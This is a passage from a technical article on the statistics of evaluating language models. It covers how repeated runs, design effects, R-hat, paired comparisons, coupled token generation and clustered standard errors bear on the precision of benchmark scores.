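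In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so D is 1/12 and L is 1/6. Running every question twice cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't avoid this limit. On true-or-false questions, it turns success rates above one half into 1 and those below one half into 0. L falls to zero, but D triples to 1/4, so the total variance of a single run is unchanged and repetition no longer helps. If the answer is a single token, Miller suggests using the model's probability for the correct token instead of sampling one, which removes L without changing D.

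### Why extra runs stop helping

Two runs of the same question have a covariance of D, because they share the question's difficulty and nothing else. Each has a variance of D + L. Their correlation, called the *intraclass correlation*, is therefore

ρ = D / (D + L)

Substituting this into the variance of the score gives

variance of the score = (D + L)/(NR) × [ 1 + (R−1)ρ ]

The first factor is the variance that NR independent runs would have. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

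effective sample size = NR / ( 1 + (R−1)ρ )

With 100 questions, ten runs of each and ρ = 0.75, which is close to the median that Zhou and colleagues measured, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.75. The 1,000 runs are therefore equivalent to 129 independent ones. A single run of each question would have given 100, so the other 900 runs added the equivalent of 29. As R grows, the effective sample size rises toward a limit of N/ρ, which is 133 here. Reaching 130 takes 13 runs of each question, and reaching 133 takes 133 runs of each.

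The same limit appears elsewhere in evaluation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives it for people's ratings of model answers and shows that some effective sample sizes cannot be reached at any budget. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that a model's repeated ratings of one item can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent ratings. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), groups of 25 related prompts with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. The same paper warns that using the effective sample size in an exact formula for counts of successes gives only an approximate answer, because the effective sample size is derived from a variance.

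The effective sample size of a long Markov chain grows in proportion to its length, because the correlation between two states fades as the distance between them increases. Repeated runs of the same question share its difficulty however far apart they are, so their correlation doesn't fade and their effective sample size has a limit. The design effect is a special case of the variance formula for a chain, which multiplies the variance of the mean by 1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − k/R)·ρₖ over the lags k. If the correlation never fades, every ρₖ equals ρ, the sum is ρ(R−1)/2, and the multiplier is the design effect, 1 + (R−1)ρ.

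The batch means method also carries over, with each question's runs as one batch. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the batch length, because the batch averages are independent if the questions are. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated data sets for each of three models, each with 99 questions and five runs per question. Resampling whole questions gave 95% intervals that contained the wider mean 93.5% to 94.8% of the time. Intervals that treated all 495 runs as independent contained it only 60% to 72% of the time.

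### The error on the exact suite

If the target is the mean on this exact suite, only luck remains:

variance of the score = L / (NR)

This variance keeps falling toward zero as runs are added. Suppose the score in the 100-question example is 60%. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which D is 0.18 and L is 0.06. The standard error is √(0.06/1,000), or 0.8 percentage points, for the exact suite and √((0.18 + 0.006)/100), or 4.3 points, for the wider population. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent gives 1.5 points, which is too large for the exact suite and too small for the wider population.

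An evaluator who runs each question only once can estimate the error for the wider population, because the spread of scores across questions includes both D and L. But estimating the error for the exact suite requires separating L from D, which takes at least two runs per question. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) builds its intervals for a fixed suite from the disagreement between runs of the same task. In a test on recorded results from a coding suite, with 1,100 answers per model, its intervals were narrower than those of a uniform baseline in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 31%.

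The choice of target also determines whether an evaluator can use a standard error as a stopping rule, as Flegal and colleagues recommend for Markov chains. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI programming tools, under which testing continues until the estimate is precise enough or the money runs out. In the example above, six runs of each question bring the standard error for the exact suite down to 1 point. The standard error for the wider population can't fall below √(0.18/100), or 4.2 points, so an evaluator who tried to reach 1 point by adding runs would always spend the whole budget without getting there.

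### R-hat with questions as chains

R-hat compares several sequences of samples, and an evaluation with repeated runs seems to supply them, one for each question. Ting gives a compact version of the formula, in which n is the number of draws per chain:

R-hat = √( 1 + (B − W)/(nW) )

With questions as chains, n is R. The within-chain variance W is L on average. The question averages have variance D + L/R, and B is R times that, or RD + L. So B − W is RD, and dividing by RW leaves D/L. The number of runs cancels:

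R-hat ≈ √(1 + D/L) = 1/√(1−ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, R-hat tends to 2 as runs are added. In a large suite it is already close to 2 after a handful of runs per question, and even a million would not bring it down to the 1.01 threshold. The suite would pass only if ρ were below 0.02, which would mean that all its questions were almost equally hard for the model.

*A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) shows from the formula that R-hat falls to 1 for ordinary chains because they all sample the same distribution, so their means converge as the chains grow longer. The average scores on two questions with true success rates of 38% and 2% will not converge, however many times the evaluator runs them. R-hat across questions therefore measures how much they differ in difficulty, and a high value does not show whether the evaluator has run them enough.

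For *m* ordinary chains, *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) shows that R-hat is approximately √(1 + *m*/effective sample size). Someone who applied this formula to an evaluation could seriously misjudge the sample, because it treats every difference between the questions' averages as a result of poor sampling. For 100 questions with an R-hat of 2, it gives an effective sample size of 33, when the correct figure for the 1,000 runs is 129.

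### Whole suite runs as chains

R-hat makes more sense if each chain is a run of the whole suite, with runs from different days, settings or providers. The draws are then the scores on individual questions, and the chain means are the suite scores. If the conditions make no difference, the suite scores differ only by chance and R-hat is close to 1. A value well above 1 means the score depends on a condition the evaluator may have thought irrelevant, such as which company's servers ran the model.

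But R-hat is too insensitive for this. If nothing has changed between two suite runs of the 100-question example, with one run per question, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.06/100), or 3.5 points. R-hat doesn't reach 1.01 until the scores are 12 points apart. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, but the scores must still be 10 points apart for R-hat to reach 1.01. R-hat is this insensitive because W includes the variation in difficulty, which is identical in both suite runs and has no bearing on whether they agree.

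Miller's method for comparing two models works better here. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, so the shared difficulty cancels, and then calculates the standard error of the average difference. Neither method can detect behaviour that none of the questions bring out, because every suite run contains the same questions. This problem is the counterpart of false convergence, and adding suite runs makes it more deceptive because the score looks more precise.

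The table sets out how each Monte Carlo concept fares.

| Monte Carlo concept | Counterpart in an evaluation | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo standard error | Error from finitely many runs | Holds for the exact suite. For the wider population, it must include D. |
| Burn-in | Discarding early runs | Fails. Fresh runs have nothing to settle. |
| Autocorrelation | Correlation between successive runs of one question | Changes. It should be zero, so a non-zero value suggests drift or stored answers. |
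| Effective sample size | NR / (1 + (R−1)ρ) | Changes. It can't exceed N/ρ. |
| Batch means | Averages of each question's runs | Holds, if the questions are independent. |
| Stopping at a chosen standard error | Adding runs until the score is precise enough | Holds for the exact suite. For the wider population, the error has a floor of √(D/N). |
| R-hat | Questions as chains | Fails. It tends to 1/√(1−ρ). |
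| R-hat | Suite runs from different conditions as chains | Changes. It tests whether the conditions matter, but not sensitively. |
| False convergence | A suite with no question that brings out some behaviour | Holds. |

### Where R-hat appears in evaluation papers

Some evaluation papers report R-hat values near 1, usually because they fitted a Bayesian model to the scores. A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over unknown quantities, such as a language model's success rate in each subject, and updates it using the recorded scores. In a *hierarchical* model, the rates for related subjects come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a subject with few questions also depends on scores from the others. The updated distribution rarely has a simple formula, so software samples it with Markov chains, and R-hat checks those chains.

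*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. By default, the framework runs four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws and 2,000 to 4,000 more for the estimates. The paper recommends an R-hat close to 1.00 and an effective sample size at least as large as the number of draws per chain, for example 4,000. The draws are of possible success rates, and the language model may have answered far fewer questions.

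In one example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, using only the first run of each. They estimated success rates of 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The chains mixed well and passed the convergence checks, even though one run per question gives no direct evidence of how much the answers vary from run to run. Running the chains for longer would bring R-hat closer to 1 but would not add any answers to the data.

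A Bayesian analysis may not need R-hat. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a model whose updated distribution has an exact formula, so there is no Markov chain to check. In the simplest case, if all success rates are equally plausible at the start and seven of ten runs succeed, the updated mean is 8/12, or 67%. The estimate is still uncertain because it is based on only ten runs.

Good convergence diagnostics also don't guarantee that the scores measure the right thing. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, obtained good diagnostics when they fitted a hierarchical model to ratings from six model graders. But answers known to be correct received high ratings only 73.3% of the time when the graders couldn't see the correct answer, compared with 97.5% when they could.

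### An explicit Monte Carlo proposal

*A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wadi and Fredette, 2025) makes the most direct case for treating evaluation as Monte Carlo sampling. Wadi and Fredette object to the common practice of scoring one answer per prompt, and define a model's true behaviour on a prompt as its average score over all the answers it might give. They prove that the average score of K independent answers to the same prompt is an unbiased estimate of this value, that its variance shrinks to zero as K grows, and that its distribution approaches a bell curve. These are the standard results for independent draws, and they apply because each answer comes from a fresh run.

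Wadi and Fredette choose K with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples are needed to detect an effect of a given size. Their test is an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the prompts' average answers with the spread of answers to each prompt. They call an effect "small" when the prompt averages vary by a tenth as much as the answers to a single prompt. Detecting a small effect among three prompts, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 320 runs of each prompt. The test statistic is B/W, the ratio used in R-hat. Researchers running Markov chains hope this ratio is close to 1, but Wadi and Fredette use it to look for real differences between prompts.

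One experiment tested 16 models for *anchoring*, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. Researchers asked each model how much it would pay for six consumer products, with 100 runs per prompt. In some prompts, they first told the model that its Social Security number ended in 95 or 15 and asked whether it would pay that many dollars. The high number raised the average offer by $31.62, and the low number reduced it by $15.70. Answers to the same prompt also varied widely. For one model and product, the standard deviation was 44% of the mean, so a single answer would have been a poor guide to the model's average offer.

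The weakness is in the tests that combine prompts. Wadi and Fredette pool about 9,300 answers to show that models' offers differ from list prices, and find an average shortfall of $6.98, which is 23 standard errors from zero. But the answers come from only 93 combinations of model and product, with about 100 runs of each. If the correlation between answers from the same combination (ρ) were 0.5, the design effect would be about 50, and the shortfall would be only 3.3 standard errors from zero. Even that would overstate the evidence for a claim about products in general, because every model saw the same six products. For a claim about only these models and products, the pooled test is too cautious, because it counts lasting differences between them as noise. The sampling framework works for one prompt, but it doesn't determine which population the combined results describe.

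*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a Monte Carlo protocol for data-science tasks that runs each request 100 times under the same configuration. *SafeLLM4SE* objects to such fixed rules because they don't connect the number of runs to the precision required.

### Survey sampling and generalizability theory

Several researchers start from survey sampling instead. Miller borrows standard errors for clustered data from the social sciences, and Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses the classical design effect to plan evaluations whose questions share a source. Survey theory also connects the two target quantities. If the suite contains a fraction f of all the questions in the population, the variance of the score is

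( (1−f)·D + L/R ) / N

When f is close to 0, this is the formula for the wider population. When f is 1, the suite is the whole population and only the L/(NR) term remains. Qiu found that leaving out finite-population terms made predictions for one coding suite wrong by 25% to 35%.

Surveys also have a rule for dividing a budget between villages and interviews, which Zhou and colleagues apply to evaluations. If a new question costs c times as much as one run, the best number of runs per question is √(cL/D). With ρ = 0.75, L/D is one third, so if a new question costs as much as 100 runs, the best number is about six. If new questions cost nothing, it is best to run each one once, but two or three runs per question are still useful in a pilot for estimating D and L.

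*Generalizability theory*, developed for educational tests, covers more sources of variation. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes how it divides measurement error among raters, test items and occasions. A "generalizability study" estimates the variance from each source, and a "decision study" then predicts how reliable other designs would be. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses this approach to audit the brands that language models recommend, because a single intraclass correlation can't show whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the scores for one model's answers to a set of conversation tasks had a variance of 0.27 between generated answers and 0.95 between model graders. Generating more answers for the same grader would not have reduced the error from the choice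 of grader.

Monte Carlo theory and generalizability theory give the same formulas for N questions with R runs each. Zhou and colleagues describe their calculation as the simplest design in generalizability theory. Monte Carlo theory is enough for a single prompt, but an evaluator who wants to generalise across questions, graders or settings needs a variance term for each.

These extra terms are hard to estimate from a few examples of each source. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks, each with four kinds of surrounding software, to see whether the models' relative positions would persist with different benchmarks and software. The generalizability coefficient, which is 1 if the positions persist perfectly and 0 if they don't persist, was 0.25. Its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the data are compatible with almost any answer. *How much of a measured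 AI preference is the model* (2026) suggests guarding against reading too much into such estimates by generating artificial data of the same size in which the source of interest has no effect, then checking how large an effect the method still reports.

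## Experiments that ask the same question many times

How much repeated runs help depends on how large L, the within-question variance, is relative to D, the between-question variance. Several researchers have measured both by running every question many times.

### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They asked 16 models to solve each one in Python, five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. They graded the programs with LeetCode's tests. One provider returned no answers to one problem, so the researchers dropped that problem, leaving 99 and a total of 15,840 graded runs.

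Luck played a fairly small part. On about 80% of the problems, the average model either passed all five runs or failed all five. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% with the detailed prompt, with a D of 0.188 and an L of 0.055. A pooled 95% interval, which treats its 495 runs as independent, is 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points if the score is meant to describe problems in general, and 4.1 points if it is meant to describe only these 99. Most of the other models showed much the same pattern. The median pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed suite.

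Repeating each question without limit would reduce the variance of a score from (D + L)/N to D/N, a factor of 1 + L/D. The median factor across models was 1.34. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so this would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. The interval would narrow by 2% for Qwen-Turbo, the most consistent model, and by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, the least consistent.

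Zhou and colleagues also ranked the models and compared each with the next. Of the 15 neighbouring pairs, 12 were too close to separate at the 95% level, including those within the top three. The other three gaps were each about 7 or 8 points. These comparisons concern programming problems in general, not just the 99 in the test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 5.5 points higher than Qwen-Plus. That gap is about 3.5 standard errors on those 99 problems alone, but the two models are still too close to separate on programming problems in general.

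Some of the measured luck may come from the grader. About 7% of runs failed because the program exceeded LeetCode's time limit, and the same program can finish in time on one submission but not the next. The temperature was 0.3, which is lower than many evaluators use, and a higher one would probably have increased L.

### How many runs to give each question

The survey rule for dividing a budget, √(cL/D) runs per question when a new question costs c times as much as one run, follows from the variance of the score. Suppose the budget would pay for B runs if questions were free. N questions with R runs each cost N(c + R), so the budget buys N = B/(c + R) questions. Substituting this into the variance of the score, (D + L/R)/N, gives

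variance of the score = (D + L/R)(c + R)/B = ( cD + L + RD + cL/R ) / B

Only the last two terms depend on the number of runs, R. As R increases, RD grows and cL/R shrinks. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens when R² = cL/D, which gives the rule.

With GPT-4.1's values, if a new problem costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per problem is √(50 × 0.055/0.188), or about 3.8, which rounds to four. A budget equal to the cost of 5,400 runs then covers 100 problems with four runs each, and the standard error for the wider population is 4.5 points. The same budget would cover 105 problems with one run each, for a standard error of 4.8 points, or 77 problems with 20 runs each, for 5.0 points.

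These designs differ by a factor of 20 in runs per problem but by only half a point in precision. Zhou and colleagues therefore think the main reason to repeat questions on a suite like theirs is to measure L and D. They recommend doing this in a short pilot, then spending the rest of the budget on new questions. A pilot gives only rough estimates. With two runs of all 99 problems, the 95% interval for the factor 1 + L/D was typically 0.54 wide, although the factor itself was only about 0.34 above 1.

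### Comparing two models on the same questions

Evaluators often care more about whether one model beats another than about a model's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the uncertainty of such comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. Wang calls variation from the choice of questions *data noise* and variation from random answers *prediction noise*. For one model's score, their variances are D and L.

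Wang uses Miller's method of subtracting the models' scores question by question, which statisticians call a *paired comparison*. For models 1 and 2, the variance of the difference on one question has two parts:

- prediction noise = L₁ + L₂
- data noise = D₁ + D₂ − 2 × the covariance of the two models' success rates across questions

When two models are compared on the same questions, the prediction noise adds up because the random variation in each model's answers is independent of the other's, but the data noise can largely cancel because models trained on similar data tend to do worse on the same questions.

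Wang illustrates the effect with HumanEval's 164 questions and two models that each answer about half of them correctly. "Averaged" means the evaluator runs each question enough times to remove most of the prediction noise.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
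| Paired, one run per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone helps modestly, because each leaves one kind of noise in place. Using both makes it possible to detect differences about a quarter as large.

In most of Wang's paired comparisons, prediction noise (the standard error from random answers) was larger than data noise (the standard error from the choice of questions). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, data noise was typically less than half of prediction noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), data noise on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of prediction noise. With one answer per question, the paired difference between these versions was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging the results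 over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

With one run per question, the total standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's accuracy, √(p(1−p)/N). Wang explains this with a simplified case in which two language models have identical success rates on every question, and those rates follow a U-shaped distribution, with most questions either easy or hard. The data noise then cancels, leaving only the prediction noise of the two models. For the distribution Wang uses, each model's prediction noise, L, is exactly half of p(1−p), so the two add up to p(1−p).

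### Why repetition helps comparisons more than single scores

Zhou and colleagues found that repetition adds little precision to one model's score, with a limit of 14%. Wang recommends repetition as a way to add a lot of precision to the difference between two models' scores. Much of their disagreement comes from estimating different quantities.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1-mini had a D of 0.203 and an L of 0.041, so D is more than three times L for either GPT-4.1 model alone. When the two models are compared, their prediction noise adds up to 0.055 + 0.041 = 0.096. The data noise depends on how closely their success rates agree across problems. If the correlation between those rates is 0.9, the data noise is about 0.039, less than half of the prediction noise. The two kinds of noise are equal at a correlation of about 0.76. On the same 99 problems, prediction noise could therefore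 be larger than data noise in the comparison, even though data noise is larger for each model alone.

Temperature also changes the balance between data noise and prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a suite of questions about what short programs do, Wang found that most of the noise in paired comparisons was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, close to the lower setting.

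The third difference is the mix of questions. In Wang's simple model, two runs of the same question have a correlation of exactly 0.5. The median in Zhou and colleagues' data was 0.74, because many problems were trivial or impossible for a given model. A suite with more moderately difficult problems would have a larger L, and repeating questions would help even a single score.

Pairing and averaging may not settle a close comparison. Zhou and colleagues also paired their models, with five runs per problem, but 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs remained unresolved. Wang's pattern also has exceptions, such as multiple-choice suites on which models score little better than guessing. All of Wang's data come from questions with right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two kinds of noise could differ in a safety evaluation that scores how harmful an answer is.

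### Ten runs of a coding agent

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so it has many more opportunities to vary than a model giving one short answer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They tested every pairing of three models with two *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results, at the pairing's recommended temperature and at zero. The runs produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent's work on a task.

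Under identical settings, the best and worst of the ten suite scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and someone who ran the suite once could have reported any score between them. The standard deviation is easier to interpret than the range, which tends to grow with the number of runs. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Ten draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points have an average range of about 4.6 points, so ordinary chance would produce large gaps like these.

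The standard deviations also give a rough value for the correlation between two runs of the same task, because L is 500 times the variance of the suite score. At the recommended temperatures, the estimated correlation is about 0.5 for all three models with the R2E-Gym scaffold and 0.74 to 0.82 with the nano-agent scaffold. The same model may therefore be less consistent with one set of tools than with another. These values are uncertain, because a standard deviation calculated from ten scores is typically wrong by about a quarter.

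Wang shows how to estimate noise more precisely from the same data. The example is a simulated suite of 100 questions that a model answers correctly half the time, with five runs of each. One can estimate the noise from the spread of the five suite scores or from the spread of results on each question. The first estimate has about 500 times the variance of the second because it reduces 500 results to five numbers.

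*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs on each suite. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. Results varied most on a suite of 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Scores on small suites should vary more, but a standard deviation calculated from three scores is typically wrong by about half.

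Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues report that variation never decreased and sometimes increased. In their clearest example, the standard deviation for the Qwen3-32B model with nano-agent rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. With ten runs at each setting, an increase of that size could easily be chance, so the evidence that variation persists is much stronger than the evidence that it grows. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent also solved fewer tasks at temperature zero, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature.

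Bjarnason and colleagues traced where the variation began by finding the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. With nano-agent, the typical pair of runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one example at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for a particular class in the Django web framework, and the other planned to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

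The example shows how a small difference can change the result, but many early differences must be harmless changes of wording, or the agents' results would be far less consistent. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, though their experiment did not test this.

They calculate how many suite runs an evaluator needs to detect a real difference between two agents. For a standard deviation σ and a true difference Δ, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level requires about

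2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)² runs of the suite for each agent

With the median σ of 1.5 points, the formula gives 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point. It includes only the variation between suite runs, so it applies only to a difference on these 500 tasks.

Repeated runs can show more than an average. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure may matter most to a user who can check each answer and try again, while someone who needs an agent to work every time would look at the 15.5%. In an extreme example from Wang, one model has a 10% chance of solving each question, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, but with enough attempts and a reliable checker, the first eventually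 solves every question.

### Asking one grader again

Evaluators sometimes ask a model grader to rate the same answer several times, in the hope that its mistakes will average out. Zhang and Martinez tested whether they do in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using 52,500 judgements. Seven open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judged whether each of 250 answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, one of which left out the reference answer. The researchers checked the judgements against human labels.

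The main results come from a set of 150 answers, about half of them correct. The correlation between two ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten ratings therefore provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size.

Zhou and colleagues calculated similar-looking correlations across all the problems, whereas Zhang and Martinez calculated theirs separately for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer with probability 0.9 and every incorrect one with probability 0.1, independently each time. In a balanced set, D is 0.16 and L is 0.09, so the correlation across all the answers is 0.64. That correlation comes from the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Among answers with the same true label, the correlation is zero, and a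 majority vote over repeated ratings would soon remove nearly all the errors.

The graders' ratings in the experiment, by contrast, were highly correlated even among answers with the same true label, which means that the graders tended to make the same mistake on the same answer each time. In a simulation by Zhang and Martinez, a single rating was right about 86% of the time. A majority vote over ten ratings was right 99.6% of the time when errors were independent and 88.5% of the time when their correlation was 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the vote was no better than a single rating.

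Treating the repeated ratings as independent also made the graders look better than they were. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that estimates error rates without human labels. Because most answers received ten acceptances or none, its estimates of the graders' error rates were low. It underestimated their total error rate in all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and data set, and its 95% intervals for the rate of false acceptances never contained the value calculated from human labels. When the model allowed for correlation, about 90% of its intervals on the balanced set contained that value, but it still underestimated errors in simulations with correlations of 0.75 or more.

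Consistency can vary widely between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used two OpenAI models as graders and asked them to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's usual verdict on that task. The median rate was only 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the tasks had rates above 20%. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of the disagreement may be due to a grader's preference for whichever answer came first rather than to chance.

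On average, a majority vote over 11 trials had a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial verdict. Eleven trials are therefore usually enough to find the verdict a grader gives most often, but Zhang and Martinez's results suggest that this verdict can be consistently wrong.

If the graders are already fairly consistent, generating new answers makes more sense than grading old ones again. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance from generating new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from re-running the same group of graders, depending on the model tested. That ratio would change with a different number of graders or a different scoring guide.

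### Giving two models the same random numbers

Averaging reduces prediction noise but requires more runs. Simulation researchers have another method, called *common random numbers*. To compare two policies in a simulated epidemic, for example, they can use the same random numbers for both, so that chance events affect both simulations alike and partly cancel in the comparison. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that this makes the comparison more precise if the two outcomes are positively correlated, and makes no difference if they are uncorrelated.

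Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. At each step, their software adds a random number to the logarithm of every token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gave it. In *coupled generation*, two models use the same random numbers at each step. Each model still gives every answer as often as it would on its own, but the two choose the same token whenever they assign the same probabilities.

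Suppose two models answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% and 70% of the time. With independent random numbers, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With coupled generation, the stronger model is right whenever the weaker one is. Their answers differ 10% of the time, always in the stronger model's favor, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Coupling gives the same precision on this question with a fifth of the runs.

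The savings were smaller in practice. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points. The saving reached 75% for sufficiently similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones, whose scores were almost uncorrelated. The method is therefore best suited to comparing two versions of one model, such as before and after compression. Like averaging, it reduces only prediction noise.

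Coupling works only while the random numbers stay matched. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes how an extra infection in one simulated epidemic can use up some of the numbers, so every later event gets different numbers than in the other simulation. Coupled generation avoids this by tying each number to a position and a token. It requires that the two models share a token vocabulary and that the evaluator have access to their next-token probabilities. The benefit may fade in long answers, because once the models choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts. Corvelo Benz and colleagues still found that coupling reduced the number of samples needed on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and on HumanEval, but they did not test agents.

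Coupling does not change the quantity that an average score estimates, but it can change a *win rate*, the share of questions on which a grader prefers one model's answer to another's. In the true-or-false example, the weaker model wins 18% of the time and the stronger one 28% when their answers are independent. When the answers are coupled, they win 0% and 10% respectively. The gap is 10 points either way, but rankings based on average win rates among three or more models can change. In a comparison of six Llama models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model tied with a compressed copy of itself under independent generation but ranked alone in first place under coupled generation. More samples would not reconcile the two rankings, because independent generation includes wins that come from one model's better luck, and coupled generation removes many of them.

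## Recorded results in which questions, turns or graders share a source

The formulas so far assume that the questions in a suite are drawn independently and that only repeated runs of the same question give correlated results. Many suites break this assumption. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a mathematics suite may contain ten versions of the same problem with different numbers. Results from successive turns of a conversation are also correlated, and different graders may make the same mistake on the same answer. Several researchers have reanalyzed recorded results to measure this dependence.

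### Questions about the same passage

If the groups of questions are independent of each other, an evaluator can correct the standard error using only the scores. The *clustered standard error* that Miller recommends is the square root of

(ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the mean score. The sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. A product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the mean, so groups that are easy or hard throughout make the error larger. If right and wrong answers are mixed at random within each group, the products roughly cancel.

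Suppose a test has five questions on each of four passages, and a model answers every question correctly on two passages and none on the other two. The ordinary standard error is about 11 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 25 points, the same as for four independent questions.

Miller calculated both errors for real results from Anthropic's models:

| Suite | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
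|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading exams) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The design effect is the square of the ratio, about 9 for DROP, so its 9,622 questions are as informative as roughly 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H loses much less information, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading-comprehension suites in Meta's Llama 3 technical report are probably too narrow.

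### Predicting the loss of precision

An evaluator who is still choosing questions can't use the clustered formula, because it requires the scores. Qiu tested whether earlier data can predict the loss of precision before an evaluation begins.

One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small Qwen mathematics model answered each problem 64 times, and Qiu then simulated 1,000 evaluations of 100 problems for each of four designs, which differed in how many templates the problems came from. The standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 points with 100 templates to 3.9 with 50, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with ten. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in all four designs, and it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

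Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 between variants of one template, using templates derived from 15 of the suite's original problems, to predict the ratio between the extreme designs. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the standard deviation should grow by a factor of √7.66, or about 2.8. On templates from the other 85 problems, it grew by a factor of 3.52.

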